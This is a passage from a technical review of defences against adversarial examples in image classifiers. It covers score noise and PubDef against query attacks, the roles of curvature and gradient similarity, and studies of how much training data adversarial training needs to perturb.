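and the difference between two noisy scores has standard deviation √2 × 0.55m, or about 0.78m. Finite differences with the largest probe allowed, 8/255 in each direction, change the score by only 0.063m per value. To reduce the noise to half of that signal, the attacker would have to average about 625 pairs of queries for a single value.

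Square Attack makes larger changes, so noise hinders it less at first. If the weights inside a square have random signs, flipping n values by 2ε typically changes the score by 2εm√n. This matches the noise when n is about 156, or a square roughly seven pixels wide in three colour channels. The effect of larger squares can still be measured, but noise makes it hard to refine the perturbation with smaller ones. In a real network, neighbouring pixels often affect the score similarly, so the minimum usable square would be smaller.

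Noise causes another problem for Square Attack, because the attack stores the lowest margin it has measured so far. If noise makes one reading too low, later changes that produce real improvements can fail to beat it.

The noise hardly affects a finished adversarial example. In the same linear model, the worst-case perturbation lowers the score by about 96m, compared with noise of 0.55m. The defence therefore depends on preventing the attacker from finding that perturbation, and an attacker who gets it another way will usually succeed.

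Rounding the scores similarly hides small differences between them. Bhagoji and colleagues rounded an undefended MNIST network's probabilities to two decimal places, and single-step finite differences with small probes no longer produced adversarial examples. Using larger probes and treating pixels in groups of 100 raised the success rate to 19% with one step and 28% with several. They knew of no commercial service that rounded its scores this way, and noted that rounding would also inconvenience honest users who need precise probabilities.

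### PubDef with noise

Sitawarin and colleagues tested two noise levels on all three CIFAR-10 networks:

| CIFAR-10 network | Noise σ | Clean | Square, 100 queries | Square, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0 | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Undefended | 0.01 | 92.0% | 71.0% | 53.2% |
| Undefended | 0.02 | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| PubDef | 0 | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| PubDef | 0.01 | 92.6% | 81.4% | 75.6% |
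| PubDef | 0.02 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| White-box adversarial training | 0 | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| White-box adversarial training | 0.01 | 85.2% | 80.7% | 76.5% |
| White-box adversarial training | 0.02 | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |

Noise raises PubDef's accuracy against a 1,000-query attack from 8.8% to 75.6% or 79.8%. It also lowers PubDef's clean accuracy by 3.5 or 7.2 points, about a third or two-thirds of its original 10.8-point lead over white-box adversarial training. The adversarially trained network loses at most 0.3 points, presumably because it has already learned to ignore small changes.

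Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that PubDef is the most robust of the three once noise is added. At 1,000 queries, this holds only for the stronger noise (σ = 0.02), where PubDef leads by 0.9 points. With the weaker noise (σ = 0.01), white-box adversarial training leads by the same margin. The better argument for PubDef is that it is about as robust as white-box adversarial training under attack and has higher clean accuracy, by 7.4 points at σ = 0.01 and 3.9 points at σ = 0.02.

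Most of the protection comes from the noise, which raises even the undefended network from 0.2% to 66.2%. PubDef adds 13.6 points at that noise level and 22.4 at the weaker one. A plausible reason for this gain is that a noisy search of 1,000 queries achieves no more than a much shorter search without noise, and PubDef has some resistance to short searches.

These figures apply to 1,000 queries. An attacker who can make more queries can send each image several times and average the answers. Sixteen repeats cut the noise to a quarter but take sixteen times as many queries, so noise protects best when the operator also limits the number of queries.

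### Other ways to disturb or limit queries

Several later defences are meant to affect honest users less. Djilani and colleagues describe one that alters the output scores to send score-based attacks in the wrong direction while preserving clean accuracy. But if the predicted label never changes, such a defence can't affect an attacker who uses only labels. Another defence adds randomness to the network's hidden features, which worked better than adding it to the input and reduced accuracy only slightly. Preprocessing the input, for instance by resizing it, made attacks that didn't account for this step about seven times less effective, but attacks designed for the preprocessing easily overcame it.

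An operator can also add noise only to the model's low-confidence answers. Most benign inputs get a confident prediction, so their scores would stay exact. Decision-based attacks make most of their queries near the decision boundary, where confidence is low, so they would get noisy answers almost constantly. A score-based attack, however, starts from a confidently classified image and could use exact scores until it came close to the boundary. Limiting the noise this way may also preserve less clean accuracy than it seems to, because noise is most likely to change the labels of low-confidence inputs.

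Limiting the number of queries does not reduce clean accuracy, but the limit would have to be very low for PubDef without noise. At 100 queries per image, its CIFAR-10 accuracy is already 22.7 points below that of white-box adversarial training. The operator must also recognise which queries belong to the same attack, and detectors of suspicious query sequences have generally been weaker than their designers claimed. Sitawarin and colleagues consider their defence best suited to tasks such as authentication and malware detection, where a failed attempt may expose the attacker at once.

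Hybrid attacks can work even under a strict query limit. With well-matched surrogates, BASES needed only about 20 rounds of feedback to beat Square Attack on Swin-L. PubDef trains on perturbations from robust surrogates and might resist such an attack better than it resists random search, but neither Sitawarin and colleagues nor Djilani and colleagues tested a hybrid attack on a network with decoupled training.

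## Measurements of geometry: why resisting transfer and resisting queries can pull apart

Two geometric properties may help explain why a network like PubDef can resist transfer attacks and still fail against query attacks. A transfer attack's success depends on how closely the target's gradients match a surrogate's, while every attack's success depends on how far the nearest adversarial example is from the image. Training can improve one property without the other. Zimmer and Karame (2026), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, found that lowering the learning rate made networks more resistant to transfer attacks but less resistant to query attacks. White-box adversarial training improved resistance to both, so the two goals don't always conflict.

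### Gradient similarity, curvature and smoothness

Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the input gradients of a surrogate F and a target G:

$$S(F,G,x,y) = \frac{\nabla_x L_F(x,y)\cdot\nabla_x L_G(x,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x L_F(x,y)\rVert_2\,\lVert\nabla_x L_G(x,y)\rVert_2}$$

When the cosine similarity between the surrogate's and the target's loss gradients is 1, the best small step against the surrogate is also the best against the target. When it is 0, that step leaves the target's loss almost unchanged.

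The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the image itself, and curvature is how fast that slope changes as the image moves. On a hillside, it is the difference between an even ramp and a slope that gets steeper with every step. For a small perturbation δ,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

where g is the gradient and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. The largest eigenvalue of H, written λ_max(H), is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most.

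A smooth model has low curvature across the data. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, measure smoothness as

$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_{\max}(H)\big]$$

and use the largest value over the data instead of the average in their theorem. The name is confusing, because a larger σ means a less smooth model.

The curvature of the decision boundary can differ from that of the loss. In logistic regression, for example, the loss is curved but the boundary is flat. Studies of score-based attacks usually discuss the curvature of the loss, and studies of decision-based attacks discuss that of the boundary.

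### Curvature and the distance to an adversarial example

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, derived the bound that Zimmer and Karame apply to query attacks. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes, ν the largest eigenvalue of H, and u the unit vector in that most curved direction. If the quadratic approximation holds, the length of the smallest successful perturbation δ* satisfies

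$$\frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert} - \frac{2\nu c^2}{\lVert g\rVert^3} \;\le\; \lVert\delta^*\rVert \;\le\; \frac{c}{|g^{\top}u|}$$

Suppose the input is a single number, the loss has a slope of 1 at the starting point, and the attacker must raise the loss by 1. If the loss is a straight line, the attacker has to move the input by 1. If the loss has a curvature of 4, moving the input by δ raises the loss by δ + 2δ², so a move of 0.5 is enough. Higher curvature therefore brings the adversarial example closer if the slope and starting loss stay the same. In practice, a change in training alters those too.

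The bound limits how small a successful perturbation can be for any attacker, including one with access to the model's weights, but it doesn't indicate how many queries a search would need.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested whether low curvature causes robustness or just accompanies it. They fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, penalizing the difference between the gradient at each image and at a point a short step away. The network never trained on the loss at perturbed images. Under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, its accuracy rose from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for white-box adversarial training. This is good evidence that low curvature contributes much of the protection.

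Gradient masking does not seem to explain the result. On a wider network with the same penalty, accuracy was 41.1% under PGD with 40 or 100 steps and 44.5% under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the loss at random nearby points. If the gradients had been misleading, SPSA would normally have lowered accuracy more than PGD did.

### A bound on transfer, and a problem with its interpretation

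Zimmer and Karame's bound on transfer adapts one from *TRS* (2021), the paper behind the gradient-diversity method that Sitawarin and colleagues compared with PubDef. The bound covers the probability that a perturbation fools both models when both classify the clean image correctly:

$$\Pr[\text{transfer}] \le \frac{\xi_F}{D_F}+\frac{\xi_G}{D_G}, \qquad D_M = \ell_M - \varepsilon B_M\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\bar S}{2}}\Big) - \sigma_M\varepsilon^2$$

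For each model M, ξ is the average loss on clean images, ℓ is the lowest loss on any wrong label, and B is the greatest gradient length. S̄ is the highest gradient similarity in the data. Both denominators must be positive.

More similar gradients raise the bound by making the denominators smaller. A larger σ for the target also raises it. Zimmer and Karame's main proposition is the opposite, that the bound falls as the target becomes less smooth. Their argument relies on an extra step, that the training settings that make a target less smooth also make its gradients less similar to the surrogate's. The bound falls only if the effect of the lower similarity outweighs the effect of the larger σ. *TRS* interprets the original formula in the opposite way to Zimmer and Karame and recommends models that are smooth and have dissimilar gradients.

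Experiments in *TRS* support that recommendation. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained only for dissimilar gradients had 0.0% accuracy under white-box PGD with a budget of 0.01 on a 0–1 pixel scale. Adding a penalty that made its models smooth over a region around each image raised its accuracy to 50.5%. If gradients change quickly, two models can have perpendicular gradients at the image and still share adversarial examples a short distance away.

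The formula is also unlikely to give a usable number at common budgets. It uses an ℓ2 budget, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. If a ten-class network misclassifies even one image in the data, ℓ is at most ln 10 (about 2.3). The denominator could then be positive only if σ were below about 0.8, even if the gradient term were zero. Measured gradient similarity and attack success are therefore better evidence than the bound.

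### What the learning rate changes

The learning rate η sets the size of each weight update during training. Large updates overshoot narrow valleys in the training loss, so training with a high learning rate tends to settle in wide, flat valleys, while training with a low rate can settle in sharp ones. Zimmer and Karame expected this sharpness with respect to the weights to produce curvature with respect to the input.

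Measurements in the extended version of *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) agree with this expectation. The largest Hessian eigenvalues on 100 CIFAR-10 images rose as the learning rate fell. The paper also compares the target models' gradients on all 10,000 test images with those of a fixed surrogate trained at η = 0.1. The median similarity was about 0.25 for targets trained at high learning rates and approached 0 for those trained at low ones. Zhang and colleagues had found the link between the two kinds of flatness marginal and unstable, so it may not hold as well for other ways of flattening the training loss.

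In their main experiments, Zimmer and Karame trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples and attacked 1,000 test images with ε = 8/255. The transfer attack used ten surrogates with various architectures and default training settings, and searched for perturbations in broad regions of high loss. The query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries. They tested single networks, ensembles whose members were each trained on all the data, and "distributed" ensembles whose members were each trained on a separate share. The table gives accuracy for a single network and for a distributed ensemble of three with randomly divided data.

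| Learning rate | One network: clean | Transfer | Queries | Three networks: clean | Transfer | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% | 75% | 62% | 20% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% | 83% | 66% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% | 90% | 30% | 36% |
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% | 92% | 7% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% | 92% | 2% | 44% |

Zimmer and Karame report in their abstract that lower rates improved robustness to transfer by up to 64% and that higher rates improved robustness to queries by up to 28%. These are percentage points, and both gains appear in the three-network ensemble, where robustness rose from 2% to 66% under transfer and from 20% to 48% under queries. The gain under queries comes from raising a very low rate to the default. Going above the default did not help either of these models against queries.

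Lower clean accuracy explains only part of the drop in accuracy under query-based attack. From the default rate to the lowest, the single network's clean accuracy fell by about an eighth, while its accuracy under Square Attack halved.

The pattern was less regular in other settings. For ensembles trained on the full data, accuracy under query attacks fell from 36% at η = 0.2 to 27% at 0.004, rose to 32% at 0.0008 and then dropped to 24%. On ImageNet, cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transfer attacks from 11% to 20% but reduced accuracy under query attacks from 34% to 12% and clean accuracy from 69% to 47%. Five MobileNetV2 networks trained on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data did well against both attacks at a middle rate of 0.02, with 54% accuracy under transfer and 42% under queries.

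Other settings had similar but mostly weaker effects. Less weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) and larger batches also improved resistance to transfer, most clearly in distributed ensembles. Momentum hardly affected resistance to queries until it reached 0.99.

Some of the resistance to transfer may come from a mismatch between surrogate and target. The attacker's ten surrogates all used default settings, so a target trained at a very low learning rate differed from all of them. An attacker who guessed the rate could train closer copies, and Fenaux and colleagues' results suggest that better-matched surrogates often work better. The experiments therefore show that low-rate networks resist surrogates trained with default settings, but not that they resist transfer in general.

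### The joint search and adversarial training

Zimmer and Karame then looked for settings that would protect against both attacks. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best settings found so far. For each type of model, they tried 100 combinations of learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size, aiming to raise both clean accuracy and the lower of the two robust accuracies. The first row below is an average over the settings in the earlier experiments.

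| CIFAR-10 model | Clean | Transfer | 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, average over earlier settings | 92% | 8% | 28% |
| One network, tuned | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Seven networks, each with all the data, tuned | 90% | 47% | 46% |
| Five networks, random shares of the data, tuned | 87% | 62% | 44% |
| Three networks, uneven shares of the data, tuned | 90% | 51% | 47% |
| White-box adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

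The paper reports adversarial training's results as differences from each tuned model, and all four sets of differences lead to the same figures, shown in the last row. Adversarial training beat every tuned model by 7 to 22 points under transfer attacks and 21 to 38 points under query attacks, but it lowered clean accuracy by 1 to 4 points.

Tuning takes much less compute than adversarial training. The tuned models needed 41 epochs on average instead of 186 at the default settings, while adversarial training could take up to 40 GPU hours per model. An operator without the compute for adversarial training might reasonably choose a tuned ensemble, but tuning is not a substitute for adversarial training where robustness matters most.

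This comparison also weakens the claim that smoothness itself makes a target vulnerable to transfer. Zhang and colleagues measured networks given white-box adversarial training at a range of perturbation budgets. As the budget grew, the networks became smoother, but their gradients became less similar to those of other models. Reducing the learning rate also lowers gradient similarity, but it makes networks less smooth.

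The same measurements may explain why training a network with a small perturbation budget makes it a better surrogate than an ordinary network, while training with a large budget makes it a worse one. With a transfer budget of 8/255, PGD examples from a mildly robust CIFAR-10 network fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 87.8% of the time, compared with 79.9% for examples from an ordinary surrogate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that as the training budget grows, smoothness improves quickly at first and then levels off, while gradient similarity keeps falling.

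### Flatter boundaries and decision-based attacks

Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, argue that the smoothness produced by adversarial training also helps some attackers. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet. Their measure, robustness gain, is the ratio of the ℓ2 perturbations needed to fool the two networks:

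$$\text{robustness gain} = \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \text{ on the adversarially trained network}}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \text{ on the ordinary network}}$$

The white-box attack was DeepFool, which treats the classifier as linear, moves to where the boundary would then be, and repeats until the label changes. Over 1,000 images, the perturbation grew from 0.209 on the ordinary network to 3.618 on the adversarially trained one, a factor of about 17. But DeepFool needed fewer iterations on the adversarially trained network, with a median of 2 compared with 4 on the ordinary one, and a maximum of 4 compared with 15.

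Rahmati and colleagues then ran three decision-based attacks on 300 images. The robustness gain was lower than 17 for all three and rose as the attacker made more queries. They attribute this to flatter boundaries, which make it easier for these attacks to estimate the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, the normal is the same everywhere, so an estimate made far from the original image also gives the direction from that image to the nearest boundary point. Moving a distance s along a boundary with curvature κ turns the normal by about κs radians. With κ = 0.1 and s = 5, the estimate would be off by about 29 degrees.

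The lower gain is weak evidence for this explanation. Suppose a query attack's perturbation is always 5 longer than the smallest adversarial perturbation, on both networks. The gain would be (3.618 + 5)/(0.209 + 5), or about 1.7, even if neither network's boundary were easier to follow. If more queries cut the excess to 1, the gain would rise to 3.8. An unfinished search can produce both the low gain and its rise with more queries, whatever the shape of the boundary. Sitawarin and colleagues' HopSkipJump results on ImageNet, which barely differed with and without adversarial training, look like an extreme case.

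A comparison between two of the attacks is more convincing. HopSkipJump and GeoDA found perturbations of almost the same size on the ordinary network, but on the adversarially trained one GeoDA's were much smaller than HopSkipJump's. *GeoDA* (2020) describes an attack that relies on the boundary having low curvature near the data, so it should benefit most from a flatter boundary. Reza, Rahmati and colleagues designed another attack, *CGBA* (2023), that is especially efficient on boundaries with low curvature.

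The adversarially trained network was still harder to fool, since the attacks needed larger perturbations at every query budget that Rahmati and colleagues tested.

### How much of the disagreement remains

Zimmer and Karame conclude that smoothness protects against query attacks, while Rahmati and colleagues conclude that flatness helps the attacker. Most of this disagreement disappears if we separate the distance to the boundary from the ease of estimating its direction. Adversarial training increases the distance and seems to make the direction easier to estimate. An attacker can then get close to the smallest successful perturbation in fewer steps and still fail because that perturbation exceeds the allowed size.

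White-box attacks show both effects. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network before and after fine-tuning it on adversarial examples, with a perturbation budget of 4 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 38.0% to 61.0% under FGSM and from 0.2% to 56.9% under 20-step PGD. The fine-tuned network classified far more images correctly under both attacks, and one gradient step now reduced its accuracy nearly as much as twenty.

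The two studies also measured different things. Zimmer and Karame fixed the perturbation budget and counted the images that survived 500 queries. Square Attack uses scores and never estimates the boundary's normal, so a flat boundary would not obviously help it as it helps GeoDA. Rahmati and colleagues set no perturbation budget and compared the sizes of the perturbations that label-only attacks found. They also relied on earlier work for the claim that the boundary is flat.

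Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, measured the boundary's curvature directly by fitting circles through points that a decision-based attack had found. For attacks aimed at a chosen label, with perturbations of ℓ2 length 30 to 40, the boundary of an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 was roughly 20 times as curved as that of the most robust of three adversarially trained versions. This supports Rahmati and colleagues' assumption. But Sun ran the attack for 60 rounds on the robust networks and 40 on the ordinary one to allow for different convergence speeds, so any help from the flatter boundary did not make up for the greater distance.

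Sun warns against using curvature alone to predict how quickly an attack will succeed. Attacks that accept any wrong label face flatter boundaries and converge faster than attacks aimed at one label. Robust networks also have flatter boundaries but are harder to attack.

One disagreement remains, about how a model's smoothness affects query attacks. Zimmer and Karame state that these attacks converge more easily on less smooth models, whereas Rahmati and colleagues expect the boundary's direction to be harder to estimate on such models. Accuracy after 500 queries can't show which is right, because it depends on both the distance to the boundary and the speed of the search. A fair test would compare networks with the same distance to the boundary but different curvature. The GeoDA comparison supports Rahmati and colleagues for attacks that estimate the boundary's normal, but it involves only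 one pair of networks and doesn't extend to random search.

### What this implies for surrogate perturbations

Neither study varied the source of the training perturbations. Zimmer and Karame changed ordinary training settings, and Rahmati and colleagues compared a network with white-box adversarial training to one without it. Using their results to explain PubDef or ensemble adversarial training is therefore an inference.

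This is plausible because training on fixed perturbations could lower the loss along the directions that surrogates produce but leave it steep or sharply curved in others. White-box training is more likely to increase the distance to the decision boundary in all directions.

However, this split does not require high curvature, since it also occurs for the two-feature target in the theory section, whose score is linear. Low gradient similarity does not fully explain the split either, because PubDef resisted transfer far better than the network that Sitawarin and colleagues trained to have different gradients from the public models. Measuring PubDef's loss along surrogate perturbations and along the perturbations that Square Attack finds would test the inference more directly than an average curvature or cosine similarity.

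## Studies of dose: how much of the training data has to be perturbed

In white-box adversarial training on small photographs, perturbing half of the training images can give almost the same robust accuracy as perturbing all of them. The fraction needed depends on the perturbation budget, which images are chosen and how much loss of accuracy the defender will accept. Perturbing more images can't make up for an unsuitable source of perturbations. PubDef, for example, perturbs every training image, but attackers with 1,000 queries per image still defeat it.

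### Four ways to measure the dose

Studies use "how much" for at least four quantities:

- the batch share, which is the proportion of adversarial examples in each training batch
- the perturbed share, which is the proportion of distinct training examples that the defender ever perturbs, with the rest kept as clean data
- the kept share, which is the proportion of the training data that remains when the defender discards the rest and perturbs everything left
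- the number of sources, meaning the different models or attacks that supply the perturbations

The share of altered texts in an epoch, the share of original texts perturbed at least once during training, and the share of originals kept can differ widely within one experiment. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) trained text classifiers on word-substitution attacks. Before each adversarial epoch, they generated altered texts equal in number to 20% of the training set and added them to the originals, so altered texts made up 0.2/1.2, or about 17%, of the examples in that epoch. They reshuffled the texts each time and ran three such epochs, so the share of originals perturbed at least once could reach about 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. They kept all the originals.

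### Batch share and the number of sources

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used an even mix for their ImageNet network. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with single-step adversarial examples. Earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 had replaced the whole batch, but Kurakin and colleagues found that the mixture worked better on ImageNet. They also gave each adversarial example a weight of only λ = 0.3 in the loss. With k adversarial examples in a batch of m, the adversarial share of the total weight was

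$$\frac{\lambda k}{(m-k)+\lambda k}=\frac{0.3\times 16}{16+0.3\times 16}\approx 23\%$$

Perturbed examples made up half the batch but supplied less than a quarter of the training signal. Training on this mix still raised accuracy under the single-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9%, with ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points. Under a multi-step version of the same attack, accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the undefended network.

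Kurakin and colleagues also varied the dose over time by training on clean images alone for the first 10,000 to 40,000 of about 150,000 iterations. Delaying adversarial training by 10,000 iterations made no significant difference, but longer delays lowered accuracy under large perturbations by up to 4%.

Tramèr and colleagues kept the even split between clean and adversarial images. The Inception v3 network being trained supplied a third of the adversarial examples when they used two outside models, and a quarter when they used three. When its share fell from a third to a quarter, the network's error on its own single-step examples rose by 13 points, which they attribute to the smaller share. But the error had risen by only 3.4 points when the share fell from all to a third, so the share alone is unlikely to explain the larger rise. Gradient masking also fell, which probably contributed.

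In PubDef, increasing the number of sources from four to as many as 24 changed accuracy by only about a percentage point. This comparison doesn't test whether perturbing fewer images would have been enough, because Sitawarin and colleagues trained every network on a perturbed version of every image, with the clean and adversarial losses weighted equally.

### Perturbing some images and leaving the rest clean

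The clearest measurements of the perturbed share come from Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*. They divided the training set into a part A, which they attacked throughout training, and a part B, which they never attacked:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[w_A\,\mathbf{1}_{A}\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+w_B\,\mathbf{1}_{B}\,L(\theta,x,y)\Big]$$

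Here **1** equals 1 for examples in the named part and 0 for the others, and the weights w are 1 unless stated otherwise. This design fixes A in advance, whereas some other methods perturb only part of each batch but eventually perturb every image.

For the results below, they ranked CIFAR-10 images by how uncertain an ordinary network was about them during its training, and perturbed them in that order, starting with those it was most uncertain about. They trained against seven-step PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and tested with AutoAttack at the same budget.

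| Images perturbed | Perturbed share | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10% | 91.9% | 52.1% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 91.2% | 59.1% |
| 15,000 | 30% | 90.5% | 63.3% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 89.4% | 66.3% |
| 40,000 | 80% | 89.4% | 68.7% |
| 50,000 | 100% | 89.2% | 69.0% |

Perturbing the first 10% of the images brings most of the benefit, since a network without adversarial training has close to 0% accuracy under this attack. Perturbing 30% gives about nine-tenths of the robust accuracy of full adversarial training, 50% comes within three points of it, and 80% comes within one point. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, perturbing half the images also gave robust accuracy close to that of full adversarial training.

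Robustness evidently spreads to classes that the defender never perturbed. When Losch and colleagues perturbed only the 5,000 cats in CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on the other nine classes averaged 37.8%. Perturbing only the cars gave 17.1%. Even on trucks, perturbing cats gave higher robust accuracy (53%) than perturbing cars (35%). But perturbing the 5,000 most uncertain images from all classes was more effective than perturbing only cats, with robust accuracy of 52.1% over the whole test set compared with 39.0%.

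The share of the training data that has to be perturbed also depends on the perturbation budget, ε. Perturbing only the cat images raised robust accuracy on the other classes by 58.0 points at ε = 0.25, 37.8 at 0.5 and 12.0 at 1.0, so a share that is enough against small perturbations may be far too low against larger ones.

The loss can also change how much robustness a given set of perturbed images provides. In another experiment, Losch and colleagues perturbed 10 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, froze the network's features and trained a new classifier on them for CIFAR-10. With the same images perturbed, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8% with equal weights and 30% when they increased w_A to balance the two parts. They also tried TRADES, a training loss with an adjustable trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With 20,000 perturbed images, it raised robust accuracy from 64.9% to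 66.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.7% to 85.6%.

### Which images to perturb

If only some images need perturbing, it seems natural to pick those nearest the decision boundary. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, did this within each batch. They computed the margin between the score of the correct label and the highest other score, and selected 25% of the images at random with probabilities proportional to

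$$w(x)=\frac{1}{|\text{margin}(x)|+\epsilon_0}$$

where ε₀ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the results under 40-step PGD were:

| Images perturbed in each batch | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 11.6% |
| 25%, chosen at random | 71.3% | 30.2% |
| 25%, chosen by margin | 79.3% | 40.3% |
| All | 78.7% | 38.0% |

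Margin-based selection appears to beat even full adversarial training here. However, the undefended network's accuracy is 11.6%, while similar networks in other studies drop to zero under PGD with this budget, so the attack may have been weak. Oddly, perturbing a random quarter of the images reduced clean accuracy more than perturbing all of them, whereas Losch and colleagues found that smaller shares preserve clean accuracy. Ye and colleagues say they also used AutoAttack, but their results tables include only PGD. On MNIST, the choice of images hardly mattered, with 89.0% for random selection, 91.3% for margin-based selection and 91.1% for perturbing everything.

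Losch and colleagues found that perturbing randomly chosen images worked about as well as perturbing the hardest ones, at every share of the training data and on all three of their datasets. Perturbing the easiest images was clearly worse. They suspect that variety among the perturbed images matters more than closeness to the decision boundary. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, however, perturbing only the hardest 10% reduced robust accuracy to 0% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a collapse resembling catastrophic overfitting. Perturbing a random 10% did not cause this collapse.

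The studies may disagree partly because they differed in how often they selected images to perturb. Ye and colleagues made a new selection for every batch, so the perturbed images changed as the network did, and most images could be perturbed at some point. Losch and colleagues attacked the same images throughout training. For a fixed subset, random selection looks like the safer choice, and it doesn't require training another network to rank the images.

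Gupta and Narayan (2023), in *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?*, used a filter that needed less computation. They added random noise of up to 60 on the 0–255 scale to each image, or drew a few random grid lines across it, and repeated both changes three times. They put the images whose predicted class changed into an "adversarially-prone" subset, about 30–40% of the data, and reselected it every four epochs. One training iteration in three used adversarial examples from this subset, and the other two used ordinary clean training.

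On CIFAR-10, this lowered robust accuracy from 86.1% to 85.5% and cut training from 49.7 hours to 25.1. On MNIST, training ran 3.5 times as fast and robust accuracy rose by one point. On ImageNet, training ran only 1.2 times as fast and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. The tests used the same perturbation budgets as training, and Gupta and Narayan don't name any stronger attack. Their CIFAR-10 and MNIST experiments were based on FGSM, which often causes gradient masking, so these accuracies are weak evidence of robustness to multi-step or query-based attacks.

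### Discarding the rest of the data

Pruning studies drop the unselected images instead of keeping them as clean examples. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, tested kept shares from 10% to 70% on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose gradually towards the result for the full dataset, measured with 50-step PGD, ten restarts and a budget of 8/255. They chose 30% as a reasonable compromise with speed. At that share, with the TRADES loss, their two selection methods gave these results:

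| CIFAR-10 data kept | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.7% | 51.8% | 49.1% |
| 30%, chosen to fit held-out adversarial examples | 77.6% | 46.1% | 41.6% |
| 30%, chosen to match the full gradient | 75.7% | 46.0% | 42.2% |

Discarding 70% of the images lowers both clean accuracy and robustness, whereas Losch and colleagues raised clean accuracy by leaving images unperturbed. Li and colleagues also replaced the subset periodically, so the network trained on more than 30% of the images overall. In 200-epoch runs, selecting a subset nine times instead of four raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 40.4% to 42.4% with the first method and from 43.0% to 43.6% with the second.

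The idea of matching the full gradient has some theory behind it. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, look for a coreset, a weighted subset whose gradient stays close to that of the whole perturbed dataset. Let Γₜ be the distance between those two gradients at step t. For a convex loss, they prove that after T steps of gradient descent

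$$\min_{t<T} L(\theta_t)-L(\theta^*)\;\le\;\frac{\Delta\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{\Delta}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Gamma_t$$

where L is the adversarial loss over the full training set and θ* is the best set of weights. Δ bounds the distance from the current weights to θ*, and σ limits how quickly the loss changes with the weights. The size of the subset does not appear in the bound. It matters only through Γₜ, so a small subset with the right gradient is as good as a large one. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the theorem motivates the method without guaranteeing any particular share.

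In experiments by Dolatabadi and colleagues, the apparent effect of a smaller dose on robustness depended on the baseline. Keeping half of CIFAR-10 raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 41.4% to about 45% under ℓ∞ training, but lowered that of a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, from 45.5% to about 42%. Training the larger network on all the data for half as many epochs raised its robust accuracy to 48.9%, so the original baseline had probably trained for too long. This run took 1,024 minutes, compared with about 1,365 for half the data and the full number of epochs. Halving both the data and the epochs kept robust accuracy at about 49% and took roughly 520 minutes.

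Another experiment perturbed a coreset containing half of CIFAR-10 and either discarded the other half or kept it as clean examples. A ResNet-18 reached 80.4% clean accuracy and 45.1% robust accuracy when the other half was discarded, and 84.4% and 39.8% when it was kept. The number of perturbed images was the same in both cases, so adding the clean examples raised clean accuracy by 4.0 points and lowered robust accuracy by 5.3 points.

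Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested attacks absent from training. They used perceptual adversarial training, which limits changes by a learned measure of visual similarity instead of a pixel norm. With a kept share of 40% on CIFAR-10, average accuracy under five unseen attacks fell from 48.0% to between 46% and 47%. With a kept share of 50% on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, the average fell by less than 0.2 points. In these tests, reducing the dose did not noticeably narrow the range of attacks the network could resist.

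### What a smaller dose saves

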